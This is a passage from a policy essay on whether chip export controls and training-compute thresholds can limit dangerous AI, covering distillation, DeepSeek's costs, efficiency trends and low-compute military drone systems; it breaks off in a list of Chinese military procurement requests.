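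It is hard to believe that distillation explains the entire difference, as these figures imply, and that talent, published research and better engineering explain none of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives examples of followers who caught up by other means. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that a method works saves a follower many failed experiments, and the estimate for distillation probably includes some of these savings.

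### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

In January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. The company said training had cost about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions on a model.

The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, which can cost far more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went on the final training runs of models it released. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its proportion, but if it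 were similar, its total research and development compute would have cost about $56 million.

DeepSeek also had unusually good access to chips. Its parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had as many chips at the time. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, so V3 is poor evidence that Chinese companies can do without American chips.

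DeepSeek's V3 run is evidence that a skilled team can build a strong model with a modest number of chips. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre supply 760 H100s without a licence, and a company as efficient as DeepSeek could use them to repeat the V3 run in about five months. Controls at this level can slow the largest training runs, but they don't stop skilled teams from training models of V3's size.

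### A gap of about six months

If the controls work, China's best models should appear later than they otherwise would. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure how far behind they are. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. The forward-looking gap is how long China will need to match today's best American models, which is less certain because it is a forecast. Both are hard to measure precisely because companies release models every few weeks or months, and a single release can change the result.

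80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

A lag of this length gives defenders some months to repair vulnerable software and prepare in other ways, which is useful but limited protection against a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that people expect China to have an equally capable model within months of it. Most leading Chinese companies also publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download those models, including any dangerous capabilities they have.

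Nobody knows how much of the lag comes from the controls, because nobody can observe a China without them. Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, in which case the controls have achieved a great deal. Or they might still be six months behind because they have less money or would rather copy a proven method than pay to discover one.

Each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months of progress, so if the controls have halved China's compute, China would now be about three months behind without them. If they have cut it to a quarter, China would be level. Nobody knows which is closer, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, which suggests a limit on their purchases, although giants such as Alibaba can also use money from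 their other businesses.

The controls may also have prompted some of the work that shortens the lag. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to use them efficiently, which DeepSeek became famous for doing, and it makes distillation more attractive. The lag in 2026 also reflects a policy with large exceptions, since Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and rent better chips for three years after that.

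### The dispute over hardware

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because enforcement has been leaky and the policy rests on a "hardware-centric approach" that AI technology has outgrown. The London think tank published the comment that April, while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places.

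Defenders of the controls see the leaks as a reason for better enforcement. The drop in trade through Malaysia suggests that pressure on a transit country can reduce smuggling. Chatham House published its criticism seven months before the United States clearly prohibited renting. 80,000 Hours argues that the controls hold China back where governments enforce them. The Institute for Progress wants tighter limits on renting, smuggling and legal sales.

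The behaviour of Chinese companies is good evidence against the claim that the technology has outgrown hardware. They would be unlikely to smuggle chips, rent them in Norway or buy a million gaming cards if chips no longer mattered much. Distillation still requires compute, because somebody must first train the stronger model and the distilled model needs chips to serve its users. However, the six-month lag supports the claim that a rival with few chips can stay close behind. Chatham House's main claim is about what controls can do "alone", and some supporters of chip controls agree with it. CNAS, for example, calls distillation a strategic vulnerability that the United States has to address separately.

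The commercial arguments are less convincing. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls had cost the company its Chinese market and that selling China more chips would keep its developers using American technology. 80,000 Hours points out that this argument suited his business well. It adds that other customers, mostly American, buy any chip that does not go to China, since companies such as Amazon cannot get enough computing power to meet demand. Huang's point about dependence still has some force, because the controls work only while China lacks its own supply of advanced chips. Beijing's instruction to hold off buying H200s suggests that it will accept a shortage now to build its own supply.

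### No limit on American developers

The controls do not limit how many chips an American company may buy. They are meant to keep the United States ahead, so a chip withheld from China usually goes to a data centre somewhere else, and the world's supply continues to grow. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. Claude Mythos came from an American company with full access to chips, so even perfect enforcement against China would not have prevented it.

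A universal limit, which would restrict even the leading developers, might delay such a model and not only a rival's copy of it. No country has tried one. It would close two of the main leaks, because Chinese companies could not rent from unrestricted data centres abroad or distil from American models that had never been trained. But it would give American companies, which have far more money than their Chinese competitors, the same reasons to evade the rules, and it would need the consent of governments that currently see AI as a race. Four years of export controls provide no evidence on which effects would be stronger.

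## Whether training compute tracks danger

A universal limit on large training runs would restrict American developers as well as Chinese ones. It would make sense only if the runs that use the most compute tend to produce the most dangerous models. This has been roughly true of general-purpose models so far. But the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, and developers can now greatly improve a model without a larger initial training run.

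### Why more compute could mean more danger

*Training compute thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that training compute tracks danger. According to scaling laws, models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, and models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities. Criminals can use many of these abilities too. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps people attack it as well as repair it. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage. A developer gains little by training with less compute to stay below a threshold, because the model will usually be weaker.

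The history of language models broadly fits this account. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It predicts that new dangers, such as real help for an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon, will appear first in models trained with more compute than any before them.

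The companies with the most chips also have large research teams and can pay for the best data, so some of the apparent effect of compute in this history may come from these advantages.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to capture.

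Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and additional training after the initial run.

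These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they measure models by their number of weights rather than by the operations used to train them. Training a small model on a lot of text can take as much compute as training a larger model on less. The comparisons do show that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, and that newer models can do more with the same number of weights.

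Her argument about prediction is stronger. To choose a threshold sensibly, a government would need to know how much compute produces a particular danger. Scaling laws do not reliably predict this, and researchers often derive them from fewer than 100 models. Some abilities improve smoothly, such as code generation, which has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Others improve erratically or appear suddenly, and nobody has shown that the ability to help with a biological attack improves predictably.

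Hooker also points out that a count of operations leaves out much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. Two models trained with the same compute get the same score even if only one has had safety training. A product may combine several models, none of which exceeds the threshold alone, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to add up their compute. The rules also did not specify how to count a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each word.

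Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her arguments to policymakers. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. That interest doesn't obviously favour her position, because a high compute threshold exempts developers of smaller models.

### Selecting models for tests

Defenders of compute thresholds concede many of these points. Heim and Koessler still argue that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the regulations that use them. They think a threshold should only select models for closer examination, and that tests of those models should determine what the developer must do next.

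The Transformer essay defends this division because tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. If the law required them for every new model, large companies could afford them but many start-ups could not, and most of the models tested would be very unlikely to be dangerous. Training compute is a cheap way to exclude those models because it rises with a developer's budget and is known before training begins. The number of users might better measure how much harm a failure would do, but nobody knows it until after release.

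This is a good defence of the reporting and testing duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. A developer loses some time and money if the threshold covers a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, and the defenders accept that it will sometimes happen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after questioning compute thresholds, likewise calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that governments be able to replace the metric as well as update the number.

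The defence does not cover a rule that bans large training runs or withholds the chips for them. Koessler and colleagues explain why using a concept from the regulation of other dangerous industries, the "risk acceptance criterion", which sets the condition under which a risky activity may go ahead. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That criterion refers directly to the harm the regulator wants to prevent.

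Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for deciding whether a company may proceed, but they are still too unreliable. Capability is a less direct measure of risk, and training compute is less direct still, because data and training methods also affect what a model can do. If a regulator relied on compute alone, it would stop harmless large training runs and allow dangerous small ones. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to trigger scrutiny and basic precautions, such as protection against theft, and capability thresholds to trigger further safety measures, including a pause.

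Supporters of a limit on training could reply that a capability test comes too late if the danger arises during training. Heim and Koessler partly accommodate this argument by accepting precautionary measures triggered by compute, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. A ban on training does not easily meet this condition, because regulators cannot test a model that has not been trained. They would need other evidence to lift the ban, such as tests of slightly smaller models.

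### The choice of 10²⁶

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the best-known compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations. Developers training a model above it had to notify the government, share test results, and describe how they protected the model's weights. Hooker notes that the order didn't justify choosing this number over a higher or lower one.

The Transformer essay suggests a reason to set a threshold just above existing models. Developers already know roughly what those models can do, so unknown dangers are most likely to appear in the next generation. If tests of that generation find nothing alarming, the government can raise the threshold and repeat the process. On this reasoning, 10²⁶ marked the limit of developers' experience with models in 2023, and was not an estimate of where danger begins. SB 53 adopted the same number two years later, when at least one model had already passed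 it.

Experts disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶, which could overwhelm the officials overseeing them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. But *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must fall if developers learn to train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

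Both recommendations can be right because they serve different purposes, but a single threshold cannot serve both. A government that wants to examine the newest abilities should raise the threshold as the largest models grow. A government that wants to keep track of every model with a known dangerous ability should lower it as training such a model takes less compute.

Hooker proposes a moving threshold instead. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the workload predictable, but the threshold would not correspond to a fixed level of danger, since regulators would examine the same share of models whether all were harmless or half were dangerous. Developers would also struggle to predict before training where their models would rank.

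### How quickly the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods or data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If the required compute falls by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to fall from one level to another is:

years = log(starting compute ÷ final compute) ÷ log(annual factor)

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). A developer could then train such a model in 100 days on about 290 H100s instead of 29,000.

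The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared about 230 language models. Some other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60, depending on how one averages the data. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

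The table shows how long, at each rate, the training compute needed for an ability would take to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to lower levels. The last column shows the time until one server with eight H100s could train a model with that ability in 100 days, a run of about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP.

| Annual fall in compute | Source | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to reach one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
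| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.0 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody knows whether any of the rates will continue for years. All of them describe general ability, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

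The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls faster than the number of operations required, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for the same money grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a factor of 3 for better algorithms, this cuts the cost by a factor of 3.9 a year, or 100 in about 3.4 years. A training run that cost $520 million would cost about $5 million after that time. The same paper warns that AI systems may take over much of the research behind these improvements, which could speed them up.

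As the compute needed to train a catastrophically dangerous model fell, a government that relies on controlling compute would have to lower its threshold for the clusters it already monitors and also find and monitor smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* concludes that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

### Why the estimates differ

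The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023 and count only improvements in pre-training. MIRI's study covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each score level on a general capability index, its author found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median slope gives a factor of 16. The factor of 60 is an average across levels, which the author weighted subjectively.

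MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress because it tracks how much less training compute later developers need to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Later developers can imitate methods that work and distil stronger models. This makes MIRI's measure more relevant to the spread of dangerous abilities than a measure of pre-training alone, but it probably overstates the speed of progress. Critics of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer developers are more likely to tune their models for the tests. Newer models also do more computation per answer, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. MIRI forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

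The data are also thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy within a few years, so a trend line may rest on only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from different tests on a common scale, warns that extending a fivefold fall in the compute needed for a given ability from one month to a whole year gives an apparent improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million, times. The study also measures the yearly gain in ability at a fixed amount of compute, which ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

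Statistical models avoid some of this noise, but they commonly assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill, who argues that this assumption is false and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one such study found.

Several other estimates fall near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4 times a year, and a study of falling prices for open models that gives about 3. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model trained with the same amount of compute that scored much higher on the MMLU test of general knowledge. The comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5. A factor of 3 therefore looks like a cautious assumption for policy, but a government that planned on it could still lose control of an ability years earlier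 than expected.

### Gains that depend on scale

The table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Research from 2025 suggests that the savings may be much larger for developers who already use a lot of compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. After adding published estimates for methods they had not tested,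 they could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, it needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers' calculations, extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, explain a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data contributes another 3.7. Together, these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

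If this is right, better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones, and a small group cannot assume it will get the full efficiency gain. It would also mean that past gains came partly from buying more chips, so limiting compute would slow future gains too. Both conclusions favour hardware restrictions.

The evidence has a large gap, however. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to about 10²³, more than a million times as much. They also left out most improvements in data and post-training. Epoch AI calculates that their results imply that, at 10²³ FLOP, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of only 2.23 a year. At that rate, it would take 5.7 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. But MIRI found much faster falls between 2023 and 2025, after developers had adopted both of the major changes. Better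 data is a plausible explanation, since developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by stronger models. Small developers can use such data too.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if a government had limited every developer to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubles each year, so a limit might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

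The two studies are compatible, because a few researchers with one server can invent a method that saves the most compute in the largest runs. Barnett's count also does not measure how much compute each innovation saves, so half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the savings.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Greater efficiency has two effects at once. More people can afford to train a model with a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Everyone, including the developers who already lead, can also train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

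Suppose a large company can afford 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one can afford 10²⁴. Today only the large company can train a model with some dangerous ability. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year for both companies, the small company can train such a model after 4.2 years. By then the large company can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would take 10²⁸ today, so it has probably stayed ahead by reaching further abilities, but the dangerous ability has still spread to the small company.

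The access effect matters most for misuse. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs a model good enough for the task, and better models elsewhere do not make the pathogen less deadly. The danger therefore grows as models with that ability become cheaper to train. A limit on the largest training runs can delay the first such model, but it cannot stop smaller developers from training one later.

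Better models may help with defence. A leading company could use its latest model to find and repair software flaws before criminals with older models exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, beyond which improving a model doesn't make it more useful. If an attack needs only a fixed level of skill, small developers will eventually have models good enough for it. Defenders can use the time between an ability's discovery and its spread to prepare, but a developer who publishes a model's weights ends that period at once.

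The performance effect matters most for loss of control. Many researchers who worry about loss of control expect it to come from systems more capable than any that exist today. The developers with the most compute will probably build those systems first, so closely supervising a few dozen large clusters could cover most of the immediate danger. This is the best argument for regulating compute to reduce catastrophic risk, because it depends on who reaches new abilities first, not on how much compute an old ability needs.

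If AI systems above some level of ability are inherently uncontrollable, a careful leading developer might recognise the danger and refuse to build one. That would give only temporary protection, because the cost of building one would keep falling until a less careful developer could afford it. Pilz and colleagues think compute oversight might then be inadequate and that governments may need to restrict the development of such models in other ways.

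For simplicity, the model assumes that every developer spends the same amount each year, has equal access to better methods, and uses only models it trained itself. In practice, large companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which both slow the spread of capabilities. Open-weight models and distillation speed it up.

### Post-training and inference

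Developers can use post-training to teach a finished base model new abilities, such as using a search engine. They can also use more inference compute per question, for example by having the model produce many answers and select the best. Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, cite estimates that such techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. With these improvements, a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform as well as an unimproved model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

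Heim and Koessler recommend that thresholds count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe its effect. If thresholds also counted post-training, regulators would have to recalculate the total repeatedly, since many companies may modify the same base model. Post-training also used little compute in the large models they knew of, usually about 1% of the pre-training total and at most about 14%. The EU instead asks developers to include compute used to improve a model before release.

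The argument that training compute tracks danger was reasonable in 2024 but has become weaker. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and that companies publish too little about post-training to estimate its trend. The Transformer essay suggests that governments could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even inference, towards a threshold. They could also cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, did. This is partly a capability rule, because someone has to test the model to know whether the law applies.

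Inference is a particular problem because it happens after the developer has reported the model's training compute. A user can run a model for longer on a problem, or supply it with books of specialist material. Hooker notes that Google's Gemini could accept 2 million tokens at once by 2024. If the material a user supplies includes sensitive biological data, the model may become more dangerous without any further training.

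Chip restrictions deal with inference better than training thresholds do. A criminal group or government that wants thousands of copies of a model to reason for hours needs many chips, and whoever controls the chips can limit the scale of the operation. Chip restrictions offer less protection against someone who needs only one good answer, because that person can run a model slowly on a few chips for as long as necessary.

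### A method that needs far less compute

All the efficiency estimates describe improvements to neural networks, mostly language models. A different method could depart from the trend. Hooker argues that a new architecture can make any compute threshold irrelevant, and that current networks are wasteful enough that a more efficient architecture is possible. Developers usually train a model on every example equally often, although it learns common patterns early. Much of the additional compute in a larger model goes into learning rare patterns that make up a small part of the data. Models also tend to forget old material when they learn something new, which makes it difficult to add knowledge with little compute.

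The amount of hardware needed for a computing task has fallen suddenly before. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics processors. Most of that reduction came from using a more suitable type of chip, so it is an imperfect precedent for a reduction caused by a better algorithm.

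Heim and Koessler expect efficiency to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The transformer, the largest change in language models in the past decade, is some evidence for their view. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it saved relatively little compute in small training runs and more in larger ones. Another method like it would help the largest developers most, and the first dangerous models to use it would probably still be trained on large clusters.

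A method that worked best on small hardware would be much harder to govern through chips. There is no evidence that one is close, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely such an invention is. Restricting large clusters might not prevent it, since Barnett's results suggest that researchers can develop many important methods with only eight chips.

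## The argument that military systems need less training compute

Armies already use AI models small enough to run on a drone. Critics of chip limits cite these models in an argument with five premises:

1. A dangerous military system can be specialised. It may have to recognise a ship or steer a drone, but it does not have to write essays or computer code.
2. Specialised systems need little training compute.
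3. Chip limits reach only people who use a lot of compute.
4. Chip limits therefore miss specialised military systems.
5. These systems could cause a catastrophe.

If all five are true, a government could enforce its chip limits perfectly and still face a catastrophe caused by military AI. The limits might, however, prevent other catastrophes that depend on larger models.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, defend most of this argument. They argue that an AI system's danger does not depend mainly on the compute used to build it, and they would judge whether a system is a weapon by its abilities and its user's intentions. They do not claim that compute is irrelevant, and Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised military AI may be dangerous even when built with little compute. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the total danger comes from such systems.

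### Specialised systems in war

Ukraine's armed forces have widely deployed models with millions of weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer board that Gupta and Reddie rate as roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training a model to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset is evidence that somebody wants such a model, but not that a navy has a working one.

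These models matter because they can make a cheap weapon accurate. If a drone that costs thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a tank or an air defence system that costs millions, the defender loses far more money than the attacker in every exchange. The attacker needs only a model good enough to hit the target, not the best AI available. Gupta and Reddie think that systems for recognising targets, combining sensor data and planning flight paths therefore matter more in a war between great powers than frontier language models do.

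Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found no communication parts that would let an operator control them, but enough onboard computing power to run software that perceives the surroundings and makes decisions. The drones selected targets independently and apparently used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Russia has continued to use and modify them despite civilian casualties.

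Other armies still depend on people. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes full autonomy as an aspiration for Ukraine, where humans remain critical to decisions to attack. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the American military mostly uses narrow AI applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. American drones still need a lot of attention from pilots.

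Small models have limits that could push armies towards larger ones. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that narrow models react quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large general-purpose models can make more complex decisions, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and need more memory than a drone can carry. If current trends continue, models as capable as today's frontier models will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years.

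A specialised system can therefore be dangerous, as the argument claims. But an army that wants drones to carry out complicated missions on their own may need a general-purpose model. Somebody with far more compute will probably have trained that model or the one it learned from.

### How little compute is enough

These models run on Jetson boards, so they need little compute to run, but training them could still have taken a lot, because a developer can train a model on a large cluster and then copy it to a small board. The number of weights is only a rough guide to training compute. The usual rule for language models, six operations per weight per token, does not apply to image models because they use the same weights on many parts of each picture.

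A rough calculation still gives a sense of scale. Suppose a small detector performs 10 billion operations on each image and training takes three times as many. If the developer shows it 100,000 images 300 times each, the total is:

10¹⁰ × 3 × 100,000 × 300 = 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

These inputs are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on them much. Even if the estimate is 1,000 times too low, training the detector would take only about a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's SB 53 applies.

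Training a system to fly can take equally little compute. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The small neural network that steers it learned by trial and error in a simulator, in 50 minutes on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming card.

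The card's peak speed is about 142 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so in 50 minutes, or 3,000 seconds, it could perform at most:

142 × 10¹² × 3,000 = 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The researchers then refined the controller with a fifth as many simulated steps, which raises the upper limit to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Rounding up to 10¹⁸ leaves ample room for the work done by the workstation's main processor. The actual total is probably much lower, because graphics cards rarely run at their peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses at least 100 million times as much compute as training this controller did.

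The estimate leaves out failed experiments and the separate network that found the gates in the camera images. Swift also flew a course it knew, and a military drone that had to cross unfamiliar ground under fire would need more training. But even a million times the compute used to train Swift's controller would be only 10²⁴ FLOP.

The claim that specialised systems need little training compute is well supported for recognising targets and flying. It is not true of every system with a narrow purpose. A language model that an army adapts to plan operations is also specialised, but training the original model took most of the compute.

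### Which chips the limits cover

The argument is right that legal thresholds on training compute cover only large training runs. But American export controls apply to types of chip, so a Chinese laboratory needs a licence to get a single H100, even if it only plans to train a small detector.

In practice the laboratory does not need an H100. The export controls exempt most gaming cards, including many that could train a controller like Swift's. Jetsons are the chips most widely used to run AI on drones, and GovAI reports that America's adversaries in China and Russia use them too. The United States could try to restrict Jetsons more tightly, but competitors already offer alternatives that they claim are faster, more efficient or cheaper.

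Even a large drone swarm would be hard to detect from its chips. By Gupta and Reddie's ratio, 10,000 drones with one Jetson Orin each have about as much computing power as 700 H200s. An inspector could find 700 H200s in a data centre but not 10,000 small boards in crates of drones, and the rules on large clusters would not apply to those boards.

The chip limits of 2026 therefore miss small systems for recognition and flight. A limit low enough to cover them would also cover ordinary gaming computers, which defenders of compute governance explicitly want to leave alone.

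Restricting the drones themselves is also becoming harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2026 that consumers can now cheaply buy drone capabilities that once gave armies an advantage. That August it relaxed its export controls, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. Drones that can fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres now need no licence for most destinations. The previous limit on flying time was 30 minutes. The bureau kept stricter controls on drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, since a buyer could remove these parts and use them elsewhere.

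### RAND's proposal to control military data

If governments cannot control the chips in these systems, they might control the data instead. A February 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute, recommends that regulators focus on specialised military training data rather than hardware that is available everywhere, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026). The report also warns that the United States no longer has a technological monopoly, so strict controls could weaken its own industry and drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers.

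A longer summary, which ChatGPT wrote for Pascal's *Export Controls in the Age of “Good Enough” AI and Drones*, gives RAND's reasoning. Autonomous aircraft often run on hardware below the current limits for chips, but their developers may need data on situations that civilian drones rarely face, such as flying without satellite navigation, dodging fire or manoeuvring against an opponent. Few civilian companies need such data, so restricting it would harm ordinary business less than restricting chips. According to the summary, RAND treats this as an idea for the future, not a finished policy.

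The proposal has practical problems. Officials would have to define military training data, recognise it, and distinguish models trained on it from other models. The summary reasonably adds that developers mix data from many sources, that a rival that can't buy a dataset may be able to capture it or collect it again, and that proving a violation could require intrusive inspections.

National Law Review's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* explains that American rules on arms exports can already apply to an AI model, and perhaps to its training data, if a company designed or adapted it for a listed weapon. On civilian data, Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that the government could use existing law to stop them.

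These measures would affect only data from the United States or its allies. Zhousidun comes from China, and an enemy can photograph warships without buying anything from an American company. Russia and Ukraine collect their own data in combat every day. Swift's controller learned mostly in simulation, so even a complete ban on sales of flight data would not have prevented its training. Data controls might slow an army with no recent experience of war and no good simulator, but they would do much less to stop one that has either.

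### What the Chinese military asks for

Evidence from China complicates the claim that armies need little compute. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report that the PLA wants large language models as well as small specialised systems. Its requests include:

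- A command system for groups of unmanned vehicles that uses a DeepSeek model.
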